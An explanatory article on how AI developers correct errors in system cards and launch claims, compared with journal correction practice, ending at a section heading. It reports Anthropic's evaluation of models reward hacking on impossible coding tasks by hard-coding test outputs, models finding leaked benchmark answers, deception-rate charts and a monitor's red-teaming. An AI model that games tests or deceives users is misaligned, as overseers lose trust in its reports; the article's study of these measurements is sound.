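# Correcting errors in AI developers' published capability and safety claims

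## What counts as an error in an AI developer's claim, and what counts as correcting it?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish claims about what their models can do and how safe they are. A capability claim is usually a score, such as the share of programming problems a model solved in a test. A safety claim is more often a conclusion, such as that a model would give no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Customers choose products based on these claims, researchers cite them, and regulators read them, but some turn out to be wrong. Scientific journals have dealt with the same problem for much longer, though not always well, and most of the vocabulary for correcting published claims comes from them.

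### Where developers publish, and who checks

A few claims go through peer review, in which outside researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Review takes months, and a company about to launch a product seldom waits. Many more papers go straight to arXiv, a public server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't check whether the results are right. According to *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), an FAQ on preprints, readers are usually the ones who notice a problem. The author can then post a revised version or a withdrawal notice, and arXiv keeps every earlier version with its original date. Moderators force a retraction or correction in less than 0.1% of submissions.

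The main document for a new commercial model is the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A model card is similar and often shorter. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue at length how much danger their models pose. The developer's own staff write and check all of these documents. Outside evaluators sometimes test a model before release, and the card may summarise their findings, but the evaluators are responsible only for their own tests.

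On launch day, the company publishes a blog post with charts, and its staff add their own posts on social media, often with no more checking than any other post gets. These probably reach far more people than the card does. Unlike arXiv, a company's website doesn't automatically keep earlier versions, so someone can replace a file at the same address, and a reader who arrives the next day will see only the new one.

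### Author, editor and seller

Neither a flawed paper's author nor the journal's owner is supposed to decide what the journal does about it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body whose guidance many journals follow, says in its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) that the editor always makes the final decision on a retraction, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. This is partly to limit the influence of business interests. In *Journal Owners and Editorial Freedom*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks owners to dismiss editors only for substantial reasons and to leave evaluating them to independent experts. RELX, which owns the journal publisher Elsevier, commits in its *Principle of Editorial Independence* (2015) to keeping editorial decisions "completely separate from our commercial interests".

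With an AI developer, the same company runs the test, writes up and publishes the results, rules on complaints about them and sells the product tested. By COPE's standard, the developer is like an editor with a conflict of interest in every case.

Journals have their own problems with handling errors. *Why research integrity matters* describes large publishers and owners that take charge of complaints and calls for retraction themselves, and one society that tried to influence the wording of a retraction in a journal it owned. COPE has no power to enforce compliance, but journals do have a public rule, so outsiders can at least point out a breach. Developers have one advantage over journals because they hold the raw data and can usually run the test again. A journal editor has to ask the authors, who may have lost the files.

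### How a benchmark score comes about

Many capability claims are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test and compare models. A score of 70% is the result of a particular test of the model, not a property of the model alone, and it depends on several choices made in testing.

A model's test score depends partly on the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at some point in its training. Developers often continue training after they start testing, so the copy that earned the score may differ from the one they sell. The score also depends on the harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and settings the tester gives the model, including whether it can run code and how many attempts it gets. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through before answering. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost. A person, a program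 or another AI model then grades the answers, and a crude grader can mark "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2".

Even with all of these held fixed, the score moves from run to run, because models choose their words partly at random. How much it moves is easy to work out. If the model solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the outcomes on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the score over *n* tasks is

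√(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *n*

Take a benchmark of 500 tasks, of which the model always solves 300, never solves 100, and solves the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 70%. Only the 100 uncertain tasks contribute any noise, so the standard deviation is √25/500, or one percentage point, and about 95% of runs will land between 68% and 72%. (The better-known formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives about two points here. It answers a different question: how far the score might shift if someone drew 500 fresh tasks of the same sort.)

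So if an outsider reruns the test and gets 69%, nobody has made a mistake. If the outsider gets 62%, the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and something in the two set-ups must differ. That still doesn't show an error, because the developer may have tested at the highest reasoning effort and the outsider at the default. In that case both scores are correct, and the developer made an error only if it labelled its score incorrectly, for example as "default".

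### Five kinds of error

Imagine a company that releases a model called Plover, with a system card.

The mildest error is a slip in the text. Plover's card misspells the name of a benchmark, for example, which harms no reader. A real case arose in November 2026, when the US National Academies postponed a report on correcting the scientific record. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), some citations gave authors' first names incorrectly. Staff checked every citation, found that the mistakes did not affect the works' relevance, and published the report five days late with an apology. Few slips need such a thorough response. But a slip can do harm if it makes a statement false, as when the card drops the "not" from "we did not test Plover in Chinese".

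Most people think of an error as a wrong number. For example, the test log shows that Plover solved 74% of the tasks, but someone types 84% into the model card.

When the benchmark or harness is faulty, the measurement is flawed even though staff copy the number correctly. For example, Plover might have scored 84% in a harness that let it open a folder containing the solutions. The developer may not be to blame, since many benchmarks belong to someone else, and a fault in a shared benchmark can also distort other companies' scores.

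A wrong interpretation of a correct number is harder to spot. Plover succeeds at only one in ten laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and its developer concludes in the model card that it could not help a novice. The score is accurate, but a novice can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, twenty attempts would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one success, though the novice might not be able to tell which answer was right. Safety conclusions are especially prone to this error because getting to them from a score takes so much reasoning.

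Last, the card may contain a false statement about how the company trained or tested the model. Plover's card states that the training data contained none of the benchmark's problems, but a contractor had supplied a batch that included some. Outsiders will struggle to catch this because only the company has the records.

One cause can produce several of these errors at once. The contractor's batch makes the statement about training false, inflates the score, and undermines any conclusion in the card that relies on it. A company that fixed only the statement about training would leave the other two errors uncorrected.

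An error is material if it is large enough to change a conclusion, a ranking or a decision that rests on the claim. Whether an error is material is separate from what kind of error it is, and the people who made the mistake are not the best judges of whether it is material. In *‘Stealth corrections’*, an article on Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, the methodologist Tom Heyman observed that public notices regularly describe changes as minor, though some of those changes may affect the conclusions.

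Whether a claim is wrong is also a separate question from whether anyone meant to mislead. The National Academies' report summary *Corrections and Retractions* recommends that editors judge a paper's reliability apart from any investigation of misconduct, and that seems right for developers as well. Finding out whether Plover's score is wrong may take a few days of rerunning tests, while finding out whether somebody knew could take months, and readers need to know about the score before then.

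### Corrections, updates and disputes

A developer can change a claim without admitting an error. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* reserves corrections for errors of fact that authors should have recognised when they published. It does not count matters of debate or later scientific developments as errors, and directs those to letters or new papers.

A correction addresses a claim that was wrong when the developer made it. An update addresses a claim that was right until the developer changed the model or a safeguard. In a dispute, both sides agree on what the developer did but disagree on whether it was a sound way to measure the capability or safety property in question.

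Suppose Plover's card reports that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If the company later loosens the filter because it was turning away honest customers, and the rate falls to 96%, the card needs an update. If instead the test included only English requests, but the card described it as multilingual, the company should publish a correction. If the card stated that half-answered requests counted as blocked, and a researcher thinks they shouldn't, that is a dispute. If the card never mentioned half-answers, the case is closer to an error than to a dispute, since most readers would take "blocked" to mean that the user got no help.

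Companies have a reason to call a change an "update" rather than a "correction", because this avoids admitting an error. Readers can tell which it is by checking whether the original claim was true when the company made it.

ICMJE's condition that authors *should have recognised* the error causes trouble for safety claims. Suppose the card states that users cannot get round Plover's safeguards, and in June somebody finds a trick that would have worked since launch. No one at the company was careless, so under ICMJE's wording this looks like a new scientific finding rather than an error, but everyone who relied on the card was exposed the whole time. For safety claims, it seems better to ask simply whether the statement was false when it was published. Developers can also avoid some of the problem by making narrower claims, such as "Our testers found no way round the safeguards in 40 hours",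 which would still be true after June.

### The journals' terms

A correction notice is a dated public statement of what was wrong, what replaces it and why. Journals also call it a corrigendum or an erratum. Under Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals*, a corrigendum corrects the author's mistakes and an erratum corrects the journal's. That distinction doesn't apply when the author and the publisher are the same company. ICMJE also asks for a new version that lists the changes and their dates, an archive of all old versions, and a prominent label on each old version pointing readers to the newer one.

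A retraction is a public statement that readers should no longer rely on a published result. COPE describes it as a way to correct the literature and alert readers, and says its purpose is not to punish authors. Honest mistakes can lead to retraction. Retraction does not mean deletion, and under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* the retracted article stays public with a clear label. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026), a paper on reforming how scientists publish, nonetheless describes retraction as removing the paper from the record entirely. An earlier edition of COPE's guidelines requires the retraction notice to name who is retracting the article, give the reasons, and be free for everyone to read.

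Choosing between a corrigendum and a retraction depends mostly on how much of the paper is still reliable. For Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, Kristin Inman, who manages ethics at the American Physiological Society, drew up a decision chart based on COPE's guidance. She reserves corrigenda for small errors that don't affect the conclusions and involve no misconduct, and retractions for findings that are clearly unreliable. When an honest miscalculation changes the conclusions but the underlying science appears valid, ICMJE gives journals the option to retract the paper and republish a corrected version with an explanation. ICMJE also called this "replacement" until January 2026, according to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*.

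Journal retraction doesn't fit system cards very neatly. A journal article usually makes one main argument, and a journal retracts the whole article. A system card may run to hundreds of pages with dozens of unrelated results, and it would be silly to withdraw all of it because one conclusion about cyberattacks turned out to be wrong. It makes more sense for a developer to mark that one claim as retracted and let the rest of the card stand.

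An expression of concern is a public warning that a result is in doubt while someone checks it. COPE issued separate guidance on such notices in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE advises editors to publish one when concerns are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but there is too little information to choose between a correction and a retraction. COPE also recommends one when an investigation will take some time, such as several months. The investigation may lead to a correction, a retraction, no change, or a finding that the matter can't be settled, and sometimes the expression of concern stays up permanently. A developer might use one if outsiders reported that Plover had trained on the test problems and the company needed six weeks to search its data.

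A stealth correction is a change made to a published document without notice. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) sorts examples from journals into changes to the content, the author information, the record of the editorial process, and extras such as funding or ethics statements. The publisher MDPI had moved articles out of "special issues" without notice and argued that none was needed because the science stayed the same. Aquarius and colleagues still count these moves as stealth corrections. In the 16 cases they describe, the special issue's editor was also an author of the article, and moving it out lowered a percentage that a major index uses to decide whether to keep listing a journal. Similarly, an AI developer might change the date of a safety test without notice. The test scores would stay the same, but the change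 could alter a reader's conclusion about whether the test came before the launch.

Julia Rohrer, a psychologist who used to run a project where scientists could publicly withdraw confidence in their own findings, told Retraction Watch that she is fine with silent fixes to benign mistakes, such as the middle initial missing from one of her own papers. She would also want a complete version history and clear rules on what needs flagging. A changelog, a dated list of the changes made since publication, provides most of this with little effort. Software companies have published changelogs for decades, and *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* points out that nobody thinks a bug fix shameful. The same paper claims that science has no mechanism for versioned correction, which is too strong given arXiv's archive and ICMJE's rules. One line in a changelog is enough to keep a developer's fix of a misspelt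 name from being a stealth correction. It would not be enough for a safety conclusion that had failed, because hardly anyone who read the original card will come back to look at the list.

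## How do AI developers announce corrections now?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts a changelog just after the cover of many of its system cards. Some entries fix harmless errors. For example, the only entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrects the first author listed for a paper cited in a footnote. Other entries change safety results, and Anthropic explains some changes much more fully than others. OpenAI instead adds dated notes to the text of its cards. Outside the cards, companies correct claims in blog posts, on arXiv and sometimes only on social media.

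### Claude 4 and the impossible tasks

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a chapter on reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task by cheating, for instance by writing code that prints whatever answer the test expects. To measure it, Anthropic's staff wrote coding tasks that nobody could solve honestly, because a test contained a bug or a piece of software was missing. They didn't tell the models about the fault, and they used an automated classifier to measure how often each model cheated. They also ran the tasks with a longer prompt, which asked the model to say so if a task was infeasible and not to hard-code test cases.

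The table shows the rates of cheating that Anthropic published in May, with the figures that Anthropic substituted on 2 September 2025.

| Model | Short prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47%, corrected to 51% | 5%, corrected to 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45%, corrected to 51% | 10%, corrected to 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (older) | 78% | 80% |

On the old figures, the longer prompt cut Opus 4's cheating by a factor of more than nine and Sonnet 4's by 4.5. Anthropic concluded in the caption that Opus 4 "may be more steerable than Claude Sonnet 4". On the corrected figures, the factors are 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4. The error was material because it changed which model appeared to follow safety instructions better.

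But Anthropic left the caption unchanged. In the corrected card, it still includes the factor of nine and the claim that Opus 4 performs best with the longer prompt, even though the table directly above shows Opus 4 cheating 19% of the time and Sonnet 4 only 7%. Whoever corrected the numbers apparently didn't reread the sentences that depended on them.

In a footnote to the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic says it "found an error" in the longer-prompt results. It gives the old and new values but doesn't say what the error was. It attributes the changes in the other column to a larger sample and calls them minor. The footnote also refers to "the previous Claude 4 system card", which is odd wording within that same card, so staff may have copied it from a later document.

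Anthropic had already published the correct figures in such a document, its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, a modest upgrade released on 5 August. The addendum refers readers to the Claude 4 card for background, but that card still had the wrong figures until Anthropic fixed it four weeks later.

### A wrong statement about training data

In November 2025 Anthropic corrected a false statement about how it had trained Claude Opus 4.5, an error outsiders could hardly have caught. The model's *System Card* (2025) stated that the only puzzles Anthropic had trained it on from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, were the public training ones. Anthropic had actually mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on some of each. The card's chart showed scores on the public test puzzles, which are poor evidence of ability once the model has trained on some of them.

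Anthropic replaced the chart with scores, reported by the foundation that runs the benchmark, on a semi-private set of puzzles that Anthropic had not used in training. In the changelog, it wrote "we incorrectly reported" and gave both the false statement and the true one, but it didn't explain how the mistake happened. The entry is dated 24 November, the day the model launched, so few readers can have relied on the old version for long. The entry is also slightly confusing, because Anthropic writes that all reported numbers came from the semi-private set, which can only be true of the corrected card.

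Eleven days later Anthropic made a batch of smaller changes to the same card. One added a paragraph clarifying that the company had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. Safety researchers care about this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The changelog lists changes by date, not importance, and this item appears between a link to a code repository and a corrected figure number, so a hurried reader could easily miss it.

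### Scores that fall when cheating detection improves

The most informative entries concern BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model searches for them online and sometimes finds a page with leaked answers. Anthropic runs software to detect this. On 6 March 2026, after improving the software, it lowered the BrowseComp scores in two cards.

| | Old score | New score | Answers flagged | Still correct after a rerun |
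|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | not rerun |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | not rerun |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | 5 |

Anthropic gives the counts, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Each question is worth about 0.08 points. Losing three correct answers lowers the score by 0.24 points, and losing nine lowers it by 0.71, which matches the first three rows. In the last row, six answers went from right to wrong, which should lower the score by 0.47 points, but the reported drop of 0.55 corresponds to seven. Either somebody miscounted or another answer changed.

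For the single-agent scores, Anthropic marked every flagged answer wrong without running the question again. For the runs in which several copies of the model worked together, it blocked the leaked pages and reran the questions, and the models still got many of them right. The single-agent scores are therefore probably a little too low, which is a reasonable direction for a company to err in when it reports on its own model. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up, so the other points on the Opus 4.6 chart of scores at different amounts of computing have not been rechecked.

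This is unlikely to change anyone's choice of model, since an ordinary rerun of BrowseComp could easily move Opus 4.6's score by more than a quarter of a point. The reason for the change is more useful than the new number, because anyone running BrowseComp on another company's model will know to look for the same leaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 and its card for Opus 4.6 both link to a blog post about the problem.

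Anthropic had made a similar change to the Opus 4.6 card on 17 February. It lowered the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating. A week earlier, it had lowered the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, from 70.7% to 70.6% without giving a reason.

### One word in a commitment

The same changelog also records a correction to the wording of a commitment. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic committed to writing sabotage risk reports, which examine whether a model might work against the people using it, for "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 described the commitment as covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On 10 February Anthropic restored "frontier",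 explaining that it wanted to mirror the original commitment accurately, but it left out "clearly".

The missing word soon mattered. On 17 February Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, described it in its card as "not a frontier model", and published a short analysis of sabotage risk in place of a full report. Under the wording in the first copy, somebody could have asked whether Sonnet 4.6 exceeded Opus 4.5 and was therefore owed a report. (The answer isn't obvious. Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower on two coding benchmarks in the card's summary table.)

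The edit passes the test for a correction because the sentence misdescribed the promise when Anthropic published it. But the edit also made the promise look narrower, a week before the company released a model to which the difference applied. If there had been no note and no Opus 4.5 card for comparison, critics would have had good reason to be suspicious.

The same changelog lists a change that may be important next to one about capital letters in footnotes. On 6 February, Anthropic changed every mention of the benchmark "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". OSWorld tests how well a model operates a computer. OSWorld-Verified is a revised version, and scores on the two aren't strictly comparable. Anyone who had already compared the Opus 4.6 score with another model's OSWorld score had used results from different tests.

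### Wrong names and missing wordings

Anthropic fairly often mixes up model names in its system cards. On 8 April 2026, a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company fixed two such errors and removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from Opus 4.6. The quotation was in a section on what the new model is like to talk to, so the wrong name made the evidence false. The corrected Sonnet 4.6 card still has a sentence concluding that "Sonnet Opus 4.6", a model that doesn't exist, stays below a threshold for weapons risk. Reusing old text may partly explain these errors, since Anthropic notes in that card that it keeps its earlier description of a test when the method hasn't changed.

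The Mythos Preview changelog also has an entry about Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the model's welfare. Anthropic "corrected findings" from Eleos in two sections "to reflect the most recent version of their report". Anthropic may have misreported the findings, or Eleos may have revised its report after Anthropic summarised it. The changelog gives neither the old wording nor the new, so a reader can't tell whether the changes made the assessment more or less favourable. This omission matters because the developer is not supposed to shape the outside findings in a card.

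Two days later Anthropic changed a companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risk that the model might act against its instructions. In the changelog, the company wrote that it had clarified that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, covered "one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system". "Clarify" seems too mild if the first version led readers to think that testers had attacked the whole system. The changelog doesn't quote the earlier text. Developers can instead report larger changes in their view of risk in the next model's card. Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" in the card for Fable 5.1 after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

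Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has the shortest changelog, a single line from June 2026 that begins with the word "Correction". It replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in a section about harnesses in which several agents work together, where tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The scores stay the same, but a score on an unlimited budget is less impressive than the same score under a cap, and costs more to reproduce. Anthropic gives no reason for the mistake.

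On 9 June, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without certain safeguards. On 11 June, it corrected figures that had "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from "max effort" to "high effort". A customer who believed the first version might have paid for more computing and got a worse result. Another correction entry reports fixing "a minor error" in the description of a figure, without identifying the error.

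The longest entry in that changelog is an update. Fable 5 launched with safeguards meant to stop people using it to develop rival frontier models, and users couldn't see when the safeguards acted. After an outcry, Anthropic made them visible, and Anthropic (2026) listed each section of the card that it had rewritten to reflect the change. It kept the passages about the model's attitude to the earlier safeguards and marked them as referring to the old version. The changelog includes no apology or reason. Anthropic gave both in a statement to the magazine WIRED, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in which it said "We made the wrong tradeoff". Someone who read only the card would learn what had changed but not that Anthropic thought it had made a mistake.

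The table compares the main entries. Anthropic usually shows both the old and the new version, and gives a reason much less often.

| Card | What Anthropic changed | Old and new both shown? | Reason given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Rates of cheating on impossible tasks | Yes | Only "an error" |
| Opus 4.5 | Statement about training puzzles | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.6 | MMMU-Pro score | Yes | No |
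| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp scores | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | Eleos's findings | No | Partly |
| Mythos Preview risk update | Extent of red-teaming | No | No |
| Opus 4.8 | Token budget | Yes | No |
| Fable 5 | Effort setting on Vending-Bench | Yes | No |

Anthropic rarely mentions who found an error. When it does, as with the impossible tasks and BrowseComp, it credits its own staff or software.

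### Three copies of one card

When Anthropic corrects a card, it can put the new PDF at a new web address and leave the old one online. At least three versions of the Opus 4.6 card exist at separate addresses. All three have the same cover, dated February 2026, although the latest includes changes made in March.

| Copy | Changelog entries | MMMU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | BrowseComp (one agent) |
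|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 70.7% | 53.1% | 83.97% |
| Second | 6 and 10 February | 70.6% | 53.1% | 83.97% |
| Third | also 17 February and 6 March | 70.6% | 53.0% | 83.73% |

The first copy has no notice that a newer one exists. The second may be more misleading, because readers who see a changelog will tend to assume the document is up to date. The copy from Anthropic with the March entries is the only one in which every score is current. Anthropic's old PDFs don't carry a label like the one ICMJE requires on old versions of articles.

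This has led Anthropic's own staff to link to the wrong copy. The Sonnet 4.6 card of 6 March announces the BrowseComp fix, but its page 9 link to the Opus 4.6 card leads to the second copy, which lacks the fix. Another link on page 14 goes to a fourth address.

Without a changelog, even a careful reader comparing two copies would struggle to find corrections. Adding the changelog page pushed the rest of the Opus 4.6 card back by a page, so page references to the first copy no longer work in the later ones. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), an entry on a site that automatically tracks changes to company documents, counted 251 modified sentences when Anthropic updated that card in July 2026. Many of the differences were in spacing, punctuation and page numbers. If one of the changes corrected a safety result, an automatic comparison would give it no special weight.

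### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI publishes system cards as pages on a website devoted to deployment safety. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April 2026, and the last line of the introduction records an update the next day, which added information about safeguards for customers who use the model through OpenAI's API. The note doesn't identify the passages that changed, and the updated page doesn't show the earlier text. This hardly matters for an addition, but if OpenAI corrected a number this way, readers couldn't tell how far off the old one was.

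OpenAI also revises earlier claims in later cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, it warns that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the values published at launch. It had also switched to a new implementation of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and recomputed the older models' scores, "so scores may differ from previous system cards". It had stopped using two tests of whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning because of problems with grading. Someone reading an older card would have to know to look in a later one to find these changes.

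OpenAI handled one odd result better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on avoiding hateful content, against 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It still published the score, with the explanation directly under the table. It didn't publish a score that excluded the translation requests, so readers have to trust OpenAI that the model's other responses were fine.

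The card also contains an error that the April update didn't fix. The text gives GPT-5.5's average answer length on one version of HealthBench as 3,893 characters, but the table gives 3,818. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and only the table's figure produces the published score of 51.8, within rounding, from the raw score of 57.2. The error is harmless, and OpenAI could correct it with one line in a changelog.

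Google DeepMind and xAI have put "last updated" dates on model cards, including those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Readers can see from the date that a card may have changed since launch, but not whether anyone corrected an error. Meta distributes its Llama models through code-sharing sites, which keep a public history of every edit to the model card. This history is more complete than a changelog because the sites record edits automatically, but it doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, and few readers would think to open it.

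### Blog posts and launch charts

In November 2025 Anthropic published a blog post about a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which Claude had done most of the work. Anthropic originally wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A day later, after many people had read the post, it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a dated note with both versions. The original figure was far too high, but several requests a second is still faster than a person can type, so the correction didn't undermine Anthropic's point about speed.

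During OpenAI's livestream to launch GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart of coding scores had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. Another chart, about how often models deceive users, showed a rate of 50.0% for GPT-5, as The Verge reported at the time, while OpenAI's blog post gave 16.5%. Viewers noticed within minutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a mega chart screwup" on social media and pointed out that the blog had the right version. The correction was quick and candid, but people who watch the recording today won't see it unless they look for it.

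A chart on page 97 of the Mythos Preview card has a similar problem. It was labelled "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview had the highest score, 80.0%, which would make Anthropic's newest model its least honest. The label was probably the wrong way round. The chart's title and the surrounding text suggested that the bars showed honesty, and Anthropic describes the model in the same card as its best-aligned so far by essentially all available measures. A reader asked about the chart in public and found what looked like the same mistake in a nearby chart on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model makes up.

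The reader also uploaded the card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to look for problems in the charts. It flagged the dishonesty chart first. Anthropic could have run the same check with its own model before publication, at almost no cost. The card's changelog of 8 April has no entry about either chart.

### Versions and withdrawals on arXiv

Developers' research papers are corrected more openly, mostly because arXiv keeps every version. A link without a version number opens the newest, and the page for an old version has a notice of the later one, although that doesn't help anyone who has already downloaded the old PDF. Authors can describe their changes in a short comments field. OpenAI first posted its GPT-4 report in March 2023 and posted the sixth version a year later, with comments noting an updated author list, corrected names and an added citation.

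arXiv's comments field is optional for revisions, so an author can change a result without drawing attention to it, though anyone can compare the old and new versions. If authors withdraw a paper, arXiv adds a new version with no text and a reason in the comments. This applies only to claims that developers post on arXiv, and most launch claims first appear elsewhere.

### Llama 4, which Meta never formally corrected

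In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick near the top of the ranking. Meta had earned it with an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which differed from the model people could download. Although Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, many readers reasonably took the score to describe the downloadable model.

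LMArena, which runs the benchmark, responded within days. It said that Meta should have made clearer that it had submitted a customised model, and it published a large sample of the votes and changed its rules for developers. The version that Meta had released ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena made the correction on its own site, and Meta never issued a correction notice. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions.

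Meta could argue that it had nothing to correct, because the score was accurate for the model that earned it and the announcement included the word "experimental". That defence became harder to accept in January 2026, when the *Financial Times* published an interview with Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out and had since left. He said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. If he is right, the problem went well beyond LMArena, because the scores taken together don't describe any single model. He didn't say which model produced which score, and only Meta has the records that would show this.

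## How often are published claims changed silently?

Nobody knows how often published claims are changed silently, in science or in AI, because these changes come with no notices to count. Researchers can only collect the cases that someone happens to notice. The largest collection began in March 2024, when René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure from a 2016 paper on the blood-brain barrier. He asked about it on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, and an author replied that the team was checking the original data. A month later, Aquarius found that the figure had been replaced without a note. The journal published a corrigendum in July, after he had complained to its publisher, Elsevier.

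### Stealth corrections in journals

In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2024) identified stealth corrections in 131 articles published between 2005 and 2024. They had no systematic way to search, so they used cases they had found themselves, cases other volunteer investigators had posted on social media, and PubPeer comments containing phrases such as "no erratum", "no corrigendum" or "stealth".

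The figures, data or text had been changed in 92 of the 131 articles, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* The rest involved changes to author lists, ethics and conflict-of-interest statements, or editorial details such as publication dates. More than half of the articles, 76, came from the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*, which had not answered Retraction Watch when the site reported on the study. After the team drew attention to the cases, at most 42 of the 131 articles got a visible response. Publishers added a correction notice to five and an expression of concern to nine, restored the original versions of 17, and retracted 11.

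In February 2026 Aquarius and colleagues added 32 more silent changes, bringing the total to 163. The publisher MDPI made 19 of these. In 16, it moved papers out of special issues. In the other three, it hid the name of a peer reviewer whom investigators had linked to a "review mill", a group that mass-produces reviews. MDPI said that privacy law required the change. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society that publishes conference papers, removed references from the introductions to three sets of proceedings. It had also published a notice that peer review for those proceedings had been compromised, and urged people not to cite the papers.

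The three Elsevier cases are the most worrying because in each, somebody replaced an image. Elsevier retracted all three articles, but only 4 to 12 months after investigators noticed the silent change. Anyone who read one of the articles in the meantime saw a repaired image and had less reason to be suspicious than a reader of the faulty original.

These counts can't be turned into a rate. If publishers silently change *S* articles and outsiders notice each change with probability *d*, outsiders will find about *S* × *d* of them. A total of 131 could come from 262 silent changes of which people notice half, or from 13,100 of which they notice one in a hundred. The study contains no evidence that favors either possibility.

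The chance that someone notices a silent change also varies a lot. Investigators mostly watch papers they already distrust, and once they spot a pattern at one journal, they find dozens of examples there. A rising total therefore doesn't show that the practice is growing, although Physics World's headline suggests it is. Investigators had registered the 16 special-issue cases by August 2024, just too late to be included in the first paper.

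Measuring how often published claims change silently would require saving copies of a fixed set of articles at publication and comparing them with later versions. The closest study, done for another purpose, is *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. In it, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) checked 608 articles on treatments for a type of brain bleed and reported the faulty ones to publishers. Publishers corrected 46 of them, and in one case an image was first replaced without a notice. That is about 2%, with a 95% interval from under 0.1% to about 12%. The publishers also knew they were being watched, because the team posted its complaints publicly. The study doesn't cover changes that publishers made without a complaint, which outsiders are least likely to notice.

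MDPI told Retraction Watch that it broadly agreed with the researchers, except about the special issues, and that it now used a public "minor correction" label for changes that don't affect the science. Aquarius and colleagues call it encouraging that they have found no recent cases of the special-issue practice. Elsevier replied that "we do not correct articles without a formal notice" and promised to look into the cases. The three replaced images came to light after that reply.

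Few people want a notice for every change. Julia Rohrer doesn't mind silent fixes as trivial as her own missing middle initial because, as she sensibly pointed out, readers have limited attention. She was much more concerned about journals silently removing figures, authors, or phrases that show an author used ChatGPT. Tom Heyman thought that silent changes to content often looked more consequential than the ones journals announce. He may be right, but the sample would look that way anyway, because people are unlikely to report trivial changes on PubPeer.

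### The scores in OpenAI's Astra post

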